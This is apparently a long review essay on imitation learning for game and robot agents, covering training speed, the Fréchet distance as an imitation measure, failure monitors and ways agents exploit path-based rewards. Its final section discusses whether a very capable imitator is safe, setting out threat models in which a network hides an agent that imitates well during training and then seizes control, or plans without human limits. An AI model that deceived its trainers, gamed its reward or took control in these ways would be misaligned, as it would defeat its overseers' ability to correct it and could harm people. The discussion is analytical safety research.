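Reinforcement learning needs many steps, but a simulator can produce them faster than real time and simulate many copies of a robot at once. Simulators that run on graphics processors can handle thousands of copies. At 20 actions a second, ten million steps take 139 hours in real time with one copy, but just over eight minutes with a thousand, if the learning algorithm can process them that fast. In 2018, training one skill in *DeepMimic* often took several days, whereas a training run in LocoMuJoCo, a more recent collection of simulated walking tasks, takes about 50 minutes.

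Faster training also reduces the time it takes to tune a reward. At 50 minutes per run, testing five versions of the reward takes about four hours, though someone still has to watch every agent and work out what to change.

A commercial game is harder to speed up than a robot simulator because it may be built to run at normal speed, with full graphics, for one player. Haller and Moraldo rejected reinforcement learning partly because it tends to need more data than one copy of a game can produce in a reasonable time. Some methods need billions of frames, and at 60 frames a second, a billion frames take 193 days. A studio that can run many copies of its game without graphics has much less reason to avoid learning from rewards.

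An invented example shows how the times might compare. Suppose a designer spends 30 minutes playing the city level and correcting the agent, and the computer needs another 13 minutes, as it did in Sestini and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that a designer using a reward needs four versions of it, and spends 15 minutes writing each one and watching the result. That takes an hour of the designer's time and, at 4.12 hours per run, more than 16 hours of computing. If a faster simulator cut each run to five minutes, the total would fall to 80 minutes, still more than the 43 minutes for imitation. If the designer then needed only two versions, the total would be 40 minutes, slightly less than for imitation.

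The comparison also depends on the number of levels. If one reward function worked in ten city levels, the designer would write it once, while recording separate demonstrations for all ten would take five hours. An imitation agent can cope with small changes to a level without new recordings, but probably not with a different city. New playing styles also add to the demonstrator's work. *UBCL* (2025), a paper on generating varied player behaviour, describes imitation as strong when plenty of human data is available but hard to extend to styles missing from the data.

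The designers Sestini and colleagues surveyed seemed wary of the time imitation learning takes. They gave fairly high ratings to an agent that learns from few demonstrations and reports when it has enough. One designer objected to demonstrating recoveries, though demonstrating them prevents errors from compounding. The survey could not measure how many minutes of play and correction the designers would need, since none of them had trained an agent.

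## Does a small Fréchet distance mean good imitation?

A small Fréchet distance guarantees that an agent's path stayed near the demonstrated one, in the same order, from start to finish. Sestini and colleagues used it to support the broader claim that the agent had imitated the designer. To support that claim, the distance should agree with other reasonable measures, with people's impressions, and above all with whether the agent accomplishes what the demonstrator did. Recent experiments, mostly on robots, provide evidence on all three, and agreement with success is the most doubtful.

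### Agreement with other measures

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *LocoMuJoCo*. They trained 11 simulated bodies, most of them models of real humanoid robots, to follow 13 recorded movements such as walking, squatting and hopping. They trained each body on each movement five times, for a total of 715 runs. They used reinforcement learning with a tracking reward like the one in *DeepMimic*.

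They compared the rollouts with the recordings using DTW, the discrete Fréchet distance, and the average Euclidean distance between rollout and recording at the same moment. They applied all three to joint positions, joint speeds, and the positions, orientations and speeds of points such as the head, hands and feet.

For each of these quantities, the three measures ranked the 11 bodies in almost the same order. The main exception was the robot ToddlerBot, which ranked markedly worse under the Fréchet distance for orientation. This may be because orientations were stored as an axis and an angle, and the angle can jump from 179 to −179 degrees when a limb turns by only two degrees. A single jump like that would determine the Fréchet distance for the whole rollout but barely change an average. ToddlerBot may also have made some brief, large errors.

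The choice of quantity mattered more than the choice of measure. Under the Euclidean measure, ranking the bodies by the positions or orientations of the head, hands and feet gave a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the ranking by joint positions, while ranking them by the two speed quantities gave only about 0.6. Switching from DTW to the Fréchet distance will therefore probably not change a researcher's conclusion, but switching from positions to speeds may.

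The agreement between the measures is less reassuring than 715 runs might suggest. The Euclidean measure differs most from the other two when an agent falls out of step with the recording, and these agents had little opportunity to do so because a tracking reward penalises being early or late. The ranking also compares agents with different bodies, and the movements are probably much harder for some bodies than for others. Two agents with the same body and similar skill are harder to rank, and the measures can easily rank them differently, as they did with the agent that took one detour and the agent that ran half a metre to the side. Agreement between the measures also does not show that any of them captures what people mean by good imitation.

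### Agreement with people

Handwriting provides a small test against human judgement. *Mixture-of-experts for handwriting trajectory reconstruction from IMU sensors* (Imbert, Anquetil and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes readings from motion sensors in a pen and reconstructs what somebody wrote with it on ordinary paper. The researchers need to measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

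They compared two models' reconstructions of the letters "f" and "e" and the word "hinder". For each letter, they thought one model had reproduced the loops better, and the Fréchet distance matched their impression most closely. For the word, one model had formed the letters better and the other had the better orientation, so they judged the results equally good. The models' Fréchet distances were also close, but their DTW values were not. They used only the Fréchet distance from then on.

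This evidence is weak because it consists of three examples judged by the researchers who were choosing the measure. Handwriting also suits the Fréchet distance unusually well, because a reader sees the shape of a letter but not the speed of the pen. In a stronger test, people who don't know the scores would compare many pairs of movements, similar to how Guo and colleagues asked 19 people to pick out the human in pairs of videos.

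Waymo has collected human judgements of driving on a larger scale. For its dataset WOD-E2E (2025), which covers unusual situations on the road, people rated several possible paths for each situation. A predicted path scores well if it is close to one that the raters liked, so a sensible path is not penalised just because the recorded driver chose another. However, this scoring rule does not show how well closeness to a single recorded drive predicts people's ratings.

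### Close to the path but unsuccessful

The best evidence on success comes from Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*. Their system learns to predict what a robot's actions will lead to, and plans by searching for actions whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal. They wanted to test it on DROID, a collection of recordings in which people operate robot arms by remote control. They had no simulator in which to carry out the plans, so they compared each planned path of the robot's hand with the path the human operator had produced. Their score, the Fréchet fidelity, is

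fidelity = (F(still, expert) − F(plan, expert)) / F(still, expert),

where F is the discrete Fréchet distance and "still" stands for an arm that does not move. Suppose the expert's hand gets at most 40 centimetres from its starting point, so that F(still, expert) is 40 centimetres. A plan with a distance of 10 centimetres then has a fidelity of 75%. A perfect copy has 100%, an arm that stays put has 0%, and a plan with a distance of 60 centimetres has −50%.

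The team chose 16 clips in which the operator picks something up and puts it down elsewhere. Earlier work had compared only the total displacement of the hand. A plan that goes straight to the drop-off point is perfect by that standard, although it never visits the object. The Fréchet distance penalises this plan for missing the detour to the object.

To test how the score relates to success, Zhang and colleagues also computed it in two simulated tasks where they could carry out the plans. In the first, a robot had to grasp a cube. They ran nine groups of planner settings with three random seeds per group and 50 episodes per seed, for a total of 1,350 episodes. No episode below a certain fidelity succeeded, but most episodes above it failed too. Some settings of a simple planner had the same fidelity as settings of a hierarchical planner, which plans in stages, but the opposite results at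 grasping.

In the second task, the robot had to close a kitchen drawer, and the outcome was how far the drawer moved. The team ran 32 episodes with each of 99 planner settings. Among episodes with the same settings, those with higher fidelity tended to close the drawer further. The rank correlation was moderate, and it remained after the team controlled for path length and episode difficulty.

The difference between the tasks makes sense, because pushing a drawer means moving the hand along a path, and an arm that follows half the path may well close the drawer part of the way. A grasp depends on the hand being in the right place, to within a centimetre or two, at one moment. Suppose one plan runs 5 centimetres to the side for most of the way but is exact at the cube, while another follows the expert perfectly except for a 2-centimetre error at the cube. The second plan has the smaller Fréchet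 distance, but the first is more likely to pick up the cube.

The score also leaves out the gripper, because its signal outweighed everything else when Zhang and colleagues included it. They compared only the position of the hand, so a hand that follows the expert's path exactly but never closes would have a fidelity of 100%.

The path tells us more about success in the level with the closed door than in the robot's task. An agent that fails to press the button gets stuck at the door, so the score reflects its distance from the goal. A robot that misses the cube can still move to the drop-off point without it. A designer can therefore rely more on the Fréchet distance when a mistake blocks the way, but otherwise needs a separate check for success.

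On the cube task, the hierarchical planner was slightly better in fidelity and much better at grasping, so Zhang and colleagues treat higher fidelity on DROID as evidence that one planner is better, but not of how much better. Even this inference assumes that the real recordings resemble the simulated tasks. They also tested plans from only one trained model for each simulated task.

### When the robot leaves the demonstrated path

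A large Fréchet distance can be just as misleading. If a robot follows the demonstrated route and then turns off towards a different goal, the gap between the two end points can make the distance large even if the robot imitated the shared part well. de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality*, where a robot learns how a person wants it to move around a room. The person wears a headset and draws the preferred path on the floor, and the robot must then follow that preference between other starting points and goals.

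Their deviation-aware Fréchet distance first finds the place where the robot leaves the demonstrated path:

1. Take the part of the robot's path from its start up to a fraction t of the whole.
2. Compare it with every opening part of the demonstration, and write f(t) for the smallest Fréchet distance found.
3. Repeat this for all values of t, and pick the point t* that is as far along as possible while f is still small. De Heuvel and colleagues weigh the two equally, which means picking the largest value of t − f(t).
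4. Report f(t*), the distance up to that point.

(The paper's formula minimizes t − f(t), which would pick a point far from the demonstrated route, so it presumably contains a sign error.) If the robot and the person share a goal but not a starting point, the same procedure works on the reversed paths.

Suppose the demonstration is a straight line of 10 metres. The robot follows it 10 centimetres to the side for 6 metres, then turns away at a right angle and continues for another 4 metres. The ordinary Fréchet distance is about 5.7 metres, the gap between the two end points. Up to the turn, f is 0.1, so t − f(t) reaches 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 there. Half a metre later, f is 0.6 and t is only 0.65, so the difference is 0.05. The method therefore selects the turn and returns a distance of 10 centimetres.

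That figure should be reported with t*, because a robot that turned off the path after 1 metre could also score 10 centimetres. The equal weighting is also a choice. If distances are in metres, completing another tenth of the path offsets an extra 10 centimetres of deviation. Expressing the same distances in centimetres would change t*.

De Heuvel and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance for four versions of their controller in four scenes. A version that receives the person's position had the smallest distance overall. The paper is inconsistent about which version had the largest. According to the text, it was the one trained without demonstrations, as one would expect, but according to a figure caption, it was one that was trained with demonstrations and also predicts where the person will walk. If the caption is right, training on demonstrations does not guarantee closer imitation.

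### Several good routes

A single reference path is also a problem when people solve the same task in different ways. Suppose the designer has to get past a long pond and records five play-throughs along the left bank and five along the right. The routes are 6 metres apart, and each is 3 metres from the middle of the water. One agent imitates the designer perfectly, taking each bank half the time. A second always takes the left bank, and a third always wades down the middle.

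Averaging the ten recordings into one reference path gives a line down the middle of the pond. The perfect imitator is 3 metres from this line and the wader is exactly on it, so the wader gets the best score even though it is the only agent that never does what the designer did. Averaging the distances instead of the paths is a little better, but it still doesn't distinguish between the agents, as in the earlier example of crossing a square.

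| Score | Perfect imitator | Left bank only | Wader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the averaged path | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average distance to the recordings | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance to the nearest recording | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The distance to the nearest recording is enough to detect the wader, but it doesn't show whether an agent has learned both routes. The earth mover's distance does, because it compares the whole set of rollouts with the whole set of recordings. It pairs rollouts with recordings so that the average Fréchet distance between them is as small as possible. Half of the left-bank agent's rollouts have to be paired with right-bank recordings at a distance of 6, so the average is 3.

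Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-D*, used this combination to evaluate agents that must coordinate without communicating. In one test, two simulated agents swap places around an obstacle, and the demonstrations show six ways to do this. The team compared its method with behavioural cloning, a multi-agent version of GAIL, and a plain diffusion policy in which neither agent can observe the other. The distances have no physical units.

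| Method | Distance, first agent | Distance, second agent | Trials with a collision, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.93 | 1.72 | 98 |
| GAIL for several agents | 4.67 | 7.99 | 99 |
| Plain diffusion policy | 1.20 | 1.74 | 52 |
| MIMIC-D | 1.50 | 1.24 | 15 |

MIMIC-D and the plain diffusion policy have similar Fréchet distances, but the plain policy collided more than three times as often. The Fréchet distance measures each agent's path separately and ignores timing, while a collision depends on where both agents are at the same moment. Two agents can therefore each follow a demonstrated path exactly and still collide.

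The second agent's results are a bigger problem for the measure. Behavioural cloning scored slightly better than the plain diffusion policy, 1.72 against 1.74, even though it hit the obstacle in 98 trials and the diffusion policy hit it in only one. Cloning had averaged the routes on either side of the obstacle and gone through it. The earth mover's distance penalises this only by how far the average is from the routes, with no extra penalty for going through something solid.

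When three agents crossed a road, as with the cube, MIMIC-D had a small advantage in Fréchet distance and a very large one in outcome. Its distances were 13 to 23% lower than those of the plain diffusion policy. The demonstrators always stayed at least 0.75 units apart. MIMIC-D's agents came within about 0.56 units of each other in 1 of 100 trials, while the plain policy's agents did so in 85.

### Precision and recall

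The earth mover's distance is a single number, so a designer can't tell from it whether an agent takes bad routes or misses good ones. In the pond example, the wader and the left-bank agent both score 3. *Orbis* (Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two problems with precision and recall, which researchers also use to evaluate image generators. Precision is the share of generated paths that lie close to some real path, and recall is the share of real paths that lie close to some generated one. The threshold for "close" depends on the spacing of the paths within each set. The left-bank agent would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, and the wader would have 0% for both.

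Orbis is a model that continues a video of driving, frame by frame. Mousakhan and colleagues estimated the car's path from each generated video and compared it with real drives that contained a turn. They used the discrete Fréchet distance and the average displacement error, which is the average gap between the two cars at the same moment. Vista and GEM are earlier models of the same kind.

| Model | Precision, Fréchet | Precision, displacement | Recall, Fréchet | Recall, displacement |
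|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbis | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Vista | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| GEM | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Orbis is ahead in every column, but the order of Vista and GEM depends on the measure. Vista has higher precision and GEM has higher recall under the Fréchet distance, while the displacement error reverses both results. The differences under the displacement error are only 0.01 to 0.02, so they may be due to chance. Still, the measures agree less here than in LocoMuJoCo. These models were not trained to keep pace with any particular recording, so speed can vary between their videos, and only the displacement error is sensitive to speed.

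Mousakhan and colleagues conclude from the lower displacement scores that all three models have trouble keeping a realistic speed. The drop in precision supports this, but Vista's recall rises from 0.45 to 0.48. Each measure also has its own threshold for closeness, so comparing a Fréchet score directly with a displacement score is risky.

### A running check for failures

A designer could use the distance f(t) from the deviation-aware measure to detect that an agent is going wrong before the rollout ends. At every step, a program would compare the path so far with the opening parts of the demonstrations and raise an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. With an agent trained by DAgger, the designer could use the alarm to decide when to take back the controller.

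In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) compared their method with others, including a monitor of this kind. The monitor follows the objects in a robot's camera image and computes a discrete Fréchet distance for each object's path. They tested it on robots that set a table or sorted waste on a conveyor belt, with 100 successful demonstrations for each task.

They scored the monitors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a monitor that ranks every failing moment above every normal one. The Fréchet monitor scored 0.346, the best of the existing methods on these two tasks, but the researchers' own method, TPC, scored 0.810. The Matthews correlation coefficient at the best threshold, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.344 for the Fréchet monitor and 0.719 for TPC.

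Rolland and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of failure. If the robot puts the cup on the wrong side of the plate, the cup may still be somewhere that cups often went in the demonstrations. The mistake is in the cup's position relative to the plate, so a monitor that checks each object's path separately can't detect it. TPC adds a penalty when objects don't move together as they did in the demonstrations.

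But TPC also uses path distances. It measures how far each object is from the nearest demonstrated path, gives recent moments more weight, and adjusts for how much the demonstrations differ among themselves. Any of these could account for part of its advantage. The weighting may help because f(t) can never fall, so the Fréchet distance stays high after one early detour even if the robot has recovered.

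The monitors based on path distances were also unstable. Rolland and colleagues repeated the test ten times, each time with a different half of the demonstrations as the reference. On the table-setting task, these monitors' scores had standard deviations of up to 0.37. A monitor whose scores vary this much with the choice of demonstrations would be hard to trust with the few that a level designer records.

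### Training on the distance

The robot model RynnBrain (2026) uses the Fréchet distance as a training reward. This is an appealing way to combine the two approaches, since the demonstrator shows the path and reinforcement learning trains the agent to follow it. A tracking reward does much the same, but it also requires the agent to match the demonstrator's timing. A Fréchet reward would let the agent wait for an elevator without a penalty.

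Like any other reward function, it would also have loopholes for the agent to find. Suppose a designer wants a reward at every step and subtracts any increase in f(t), the distance between the path so far and the best-fitting opening part of the demonstration. An agent that never leaves the starting point fits the first moment of the demonstration perfectly, so its f(t) stays at zero and it earns the highest possible reward. The designer can fix this by comparing complete paths, but then the reward comes only at the end of the episode.

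The complete distance has a subtler loophole because only the worst deviation counts. Suppose a new obstacle forces the agent 1 metre off the demonstrated route at one point. The agent can then stray up to 1 metre anywhere else without increasing the distance. If the designer also rewards speed, the agent will cut corners. A straight cut that passes 1 metre from the point of a right-angled corner saves about 0.8 metres, so ten such cuts shorten the route by about 8 metres with no change in the Fréchet distance. An agent trained on DTW would lose reward for every corner it cut.

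The agent can also exploit anything the path leaves out. The distance stays the same if the agent faces away from the goal, walks at an absurd speed or fails to close its gripper. Adding orientation, speed and gripper state to the path brings back the problem of choosing weights.

So training on the distance brings back the problem of a misspecified reward, though in a milder form. A reward for approaching the goal does not constrain the route, and an agent can score well by waiting at a closed door. An agent with a complete Fréchet distance of half a metre must have kept within half a metre of the demonstrated route, but it can still exploit the reward through how it moves along the route and what it does there.

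Using the distance as a training objective also means it no longer provides an independent check. Al-Hafez and colleagues compared tracking with GAIL on one humanoid robot. On every measure the team used, the agents trained by tracking had about half the error of the GAIL agents in joint positions and in the positions and orientations of the head, hands and feet. They did follow the recordings more closely, but the test favoured tracking, because the tracking reward had scored those same quantities throughout training, while GAIL's reward came from a discriminator. Zhang and colleagues' planner, by contrast, was not designed to minimise the Fréchet distance. A planner that was might reach a high fidelity with even fewer successful grasps.

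### What to report

A Fréchet distance is only useful to other people if they know how the researchers computed it. A report should cover at least these points:

- Variant: whether the distance is continuous, discrete or deviation-aware. For the deviation-aware version, the report should include t* and the weighting.
- Units: metres, if the path contains only positions. If it also contains angles or time, the report should give the conversion.
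- Resampling: how far apart the points are, and whether they are evenly spaced in time or along the path. Zhang and colleagues' clips have 36 steps at five frames a second but only about seven at one frame a second, which makes the discrete distance much coarser.
- Pairing: whether each rollout is compared with the nearest demonstration, with all of them on average, or through an earth mover's distance. The report should also state whether failed rollouts and partial corrections count.
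- Spread: a median as well as a mean. In LocoMuJoCo, a few failed training runs had errors 50 to 500 times the typical one, enough to dominate any average.
- Human baseline: the distance between different recordings of people doing the same task, computed in the same way. If a designer's own play-throughs are typically 0.7 metres apart, an agent at 0.8 metres is about as close as a person would be. If they are 0.1 metres apart, the same agent is a poor copy.
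- Success: the share of rollouts that complete the task, together with any event that the path leaves out, such as a collision or a failed grasp.

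## Would a very capable imitator be safe?

The control argument matters far more for an AI that is capable enough to take power away from people than for a game-testing agent. If training on demonstrations keeps an agent within the range of what people do, it should also keep a very capable agent from killing everyone. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue for roughly this conclusion:

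1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did would then accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, and an advanced imitator will probably come close.
5. So an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction.

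The conclusion doesn't cover lesser harms, since a good imitation of a swindler would swindle people. It also applies only to systems trained purely by imitation. The argument no longer holds if a task reward is added to the training, and Cohen and colleagues showed that limiting the system's KL divergence from an imitator does not reliably restore it.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Training compares the imitator with people only in recorded situations, and a system in a position to take over the world would be in a very different situation. Cohen and Hutter reply that anyone who expects good imitation to lead to catastrophe should explain how, and make every step plausible. They examine six attempts at such an explanation.

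### A part that directs attention

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, made one of these arguments in 2008. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, it has five steps:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
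4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and take control.

Cohen and Hutter object that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, and that world domination would do little to help achieve it. Their main reply concerns how the attention-directing part would model the effects of its choices, which it must do to pursue a goal. A narrow model covers only the computation that produces the prediction, and ends when the prediction is finished. A wide model also covers effects on the physical computer and, through it, on the rest of the world.

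Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable effect on its surroundings before it produces an output. Cohen and Hutter expect the part to rely on the narrow model because it is simpler. The part would then have no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model needs additional rules, even though a good predictor of human behaviour already contains a great deal of information about the Earth, including the computer it runs on. That information covers the choices the part actually makes, but planning also requires predicting what would happen if the part chose differently.

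This reply is most convincing for an imitator trained on a fixed set of recordings. With DAgger, the agent's actions affect which states it sees later, so the training data would contain some evidence that its choices have wider effects. Even then, the part would need a goal that extends beyond the current prediction, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary supervised training would produce one.

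### An agent hidden in the network

The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They wrote mainly about reinforcement learning and claimed only that deception might happen. Cohen and Hutter adapt their argument to imitation:

1. Training adjusts a neural network until it gives high probabilities to the recorded human actions.
2. A network could achieve this by simulating how a person would behave.
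3. It could also contain an agent with a goal of its own, which knows that it is in training and that bad imitation would lead to changes in its parameters.
4. That agent would imitate people well throughout training in order to protect its goal.
5. Training could not distinguish the two networks, because both match the recordings.
6. Once in use, the hidden agent would stop imitating and take control.

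Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would acquire the beliefs in step 3. Its task does not require it to think of itself as persisting after the next adjustment of the network. It does not even need a view about which part of the world it "is", since planning programs work well without one.

They also doubt that a hidden agent could protect itself. To pass as human, the network must contain a component that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve that component's output every time, which takes no intelligence. The agent's parameters would be more useful for improving the imitation, so each round of training should weaken the agent, whatever it does.

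Cohen and Hutter say this casts grave doubt on the deception argument but does not conclusively refute it, because it depends on how future networks are built. If the agent and the imitating component share parameters, the erosion is harder to predict. The experiments on emergent misalignment are also a reason for caution, because some bad behaviour survived further training and reappeared when a prompt resembled the original harmful examples.

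Researchers could test the erosion claim by building a small network with a planted agent that approves the imitating component's output during training and does something else afterwards. They could then continue the imitation training and measure how long the planted behaviour lasts.

### Four other arguments

- Cartesian demon (Paul Christiano, 2016): A predictor that considers many explanations of its data may take seriously the idea that intelligent beings are broadcasting the data, and that they will insert a "mistake" at the right moment to gain control of our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor would find it simpler to suppose that the data come from the kind of world such beings would want to influence, and leave out the beings.
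- Simplicity of optimality (David Krueger, 2019): "Achieve this goal" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler rule and pursue the goal without human limits. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning.
- Character destiny (Gwern Branwen, 2022): An imitator of human writing may treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about an AI that destroys humanity, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that somebody would have to set this up deliberately, and that a human author could not write a plan for taking over the world that actually worked.
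- Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky, 2023): An imitator that can simulate people working out how to achieve their ends must contain the ability to do so, and that part may discover that controlling humanity is the best means. Cohen and Hutter reply that it would reason about as well as people do, and that working out a plan inside a simulation does not carry it out.

Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will build, and Branwen considers the story scenario merely plausible enough to discuss.

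### Planning without the human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that an imitator could be unsafe because of an ordinary error in learning, without any hidden agent or outside intelligence. People plan, so a good imitator of people has to learn some form of planning, but it probably won't learn exactly the right form. For instance, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit.

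Suppose a level designer is recorded spending an afternoon checking whether a door opens. The designer tries it five times and goes home. A planner with no limit would keep testing the door forever to become slightly more certain, and would prevent anyone from switching off the game. A recording that includes the designer going home is therefore strong evidence against unlimited planning, whereas one that stops while the designer is still at the door is consistent with both limited and unlimited planning.

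Cohen and Hutter's reply relies on the second kind of recording. No person has ever seized the world's resources to make sure a task gets finished, so all human behaviour is evidence against unlimited planning. That seems right for an ideal learner with plenty of data. Krueger considers this a very good point but thinks that neural networks may learn less smoothly. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the human limits, which would leave a dangerous period in between. The degree of danger depends on whether the half-trained network can act in the world, and a developer can prevent this by keeping it disconnected until training is finished.

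A commenter on Krueger's post suggested training a discriminator to distinguish the imitator from the person, much as in GAIL. If the imitator tried to take over a laboratory, even a simple discriminator should detect the difference, because the person would not do that. Detecting subtler plans might require a discriminator that can inspect the imitator's internal activity. Krueger doubted that developers working to a deadline would have a discriminator good enough to rely on.

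### What people would do with the power

An imitator could also be dangerous because it is accurate. When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected to its use of history. He argued that no human has gained total control over humanity because none has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they could. Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe, but for a different reason: he doubts that imitation will make them powerful enough to take over.

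Grilo replied that most people lose interest in further wealth and power beyond a certain point, and that someone who receives 10 million dollars is more likely to invest it safely than to gamble it for the 10 trillion that might help them control the world. Grilo added that people usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would keep one another in check. Barnett answered that people gain power slowly because of limits on what they can do, which is little evidence of what they want. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

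Barnett's objection makes step 1 much weaker evidence of human restraint. It affects step 2 less, because most people would presumably not want everyone, including their own families, to die. But Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction does not rule out a faithful copy of a person becoming a tyrant.

Geoffrey Miller, in the same discussion, called the whole argument naive because some people want humanity to die out, and an imitator of them might too. A developer can choose the demonstrators more carefully, though this is hard with a large collection of text from the internet. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, another online discussion, worried that people may not behave safely in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them may not either. Careful selection does not remove this worry. An imitation that runs a hundred times faster than a person, in thousands of copies,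 would be in circumstances that no demonstrator has experienced.

### An imitator that asks for help

One way to deal with unfamiliar situations is to have the imitator hand the decision back to the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this and proved some guarantees for it. Earlier theory, including the theory behind DAgger, assumes that the agent can start the task again after a mistake. A game level can restart, but a driver with only one car cannot learn by crashing it, and humanity could not learn from its own extinction. The new imitator therefore learns while it acts, in a world that never resets:

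1. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that expresses how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, models that predicted the action well gain weight.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those it should take seriously. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
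3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The third model stays because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but the fourth is dropped because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

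Suppose only two models remain and the agent has to go left or right. One model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining 0.1. If both models gave the same probabilities, the imitator would never ask.

The rule makes the largest difference for dangerous actions. If two models are equally plausible, and one gives jumping off a ledge a probability of 10% while the other gives it zero, an imitator that averages them will jump 5% of the time. An imitator that follows the rule will never jump unless the demonstrator chooses to.

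### What the guarantee covers

As long as the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The imitator also asks the demonstrator to act with probability θ, so the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. In the example, if the model with 0.7 and 0.3 is correct, the agent goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, which is 1.1 times the demonstrator's 0.3. Over ten such steps, no sequence of events can be more than 1.1¹⁰ (about 2.6) times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator acted throughout.

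Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove three general results, where w is the initial weight of the true demonstrator's model:

- Asking becomes rare. The expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is finite, so θ has to shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether.
- With a probability of at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays among the kept ones for ever.
- If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, there is an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge, provided the true model is always kept. This limit approaches zero as the demonstrator's own probability does.

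The last result also requires that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. It holds however bad the event is, whereas the earlier theory assumes a maximum loss. This makes the last result suitable for thinking about catastrophes.

The numbers are much less reassuring. With two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the formula gives a limit below 100% over 100 steps only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below roughly 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. For short periods, multiplying the factors 1 + θ gives a far better limit. The general formula becomes more useful over very long periods because it accounts for asking becoming rarer.

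In a simulation, the imitator did far better than the formulas suggest. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and it had about half a million possible models of the agent's choices. A client would quit after noticing that the choices no longer matched their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of those.

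A real person is much harder to model than this travel agent. The guarantee assumes that one model on the list describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. They can offer no general advice on how to estimate w, so the developer has to set α well below w without knowing it. A list rich enough to include an exact model of a person would be far too long for a computer to work through. The demonstrator also has to stay available indefinitely, which would be difficult if the imitator acted a hundred times faster than a person.

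Developers can approximate the idea by training several networks and returning control to the demonstrator when the networks disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator of this kind was more robust. But networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, and then control does not return to the demonstrator because the networks agree.

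### Whether a safe imitator would be useful enough

An imitator limited by its demonstrators could be perfectly safe and still do little to protect anyone from more capable systems trained on rewards. Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful and has called imitation the easiest route to alignment, which means building an AI that wants what its user wants. Such an AI has to understand the user's values in detail and act on them, and Wyeth thinks that getting it to act on them is surprisingly hard. An accurate imitation of the user does both, because it makes decisions from the same values in the same way.

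In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth compares imitating a person to copying that person's mind into a computer. The imitation could run faster than the original and spend the extra time researching how to make more powerful AI safe. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Wyeth suspects that large neural networks do not imitate safely by default.

One reason for doubt is Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person is harder than being one. A program can produce something the person might say by running a simulation of them once, but to calculate how likely they were to say a particular sentence, it might have to run the simulation many times and count the results. Training usually requires the imitator to calculate such probabilities, so it may produce a system smarter than the person it imitates, as an actress can be smarter than the character she plays.

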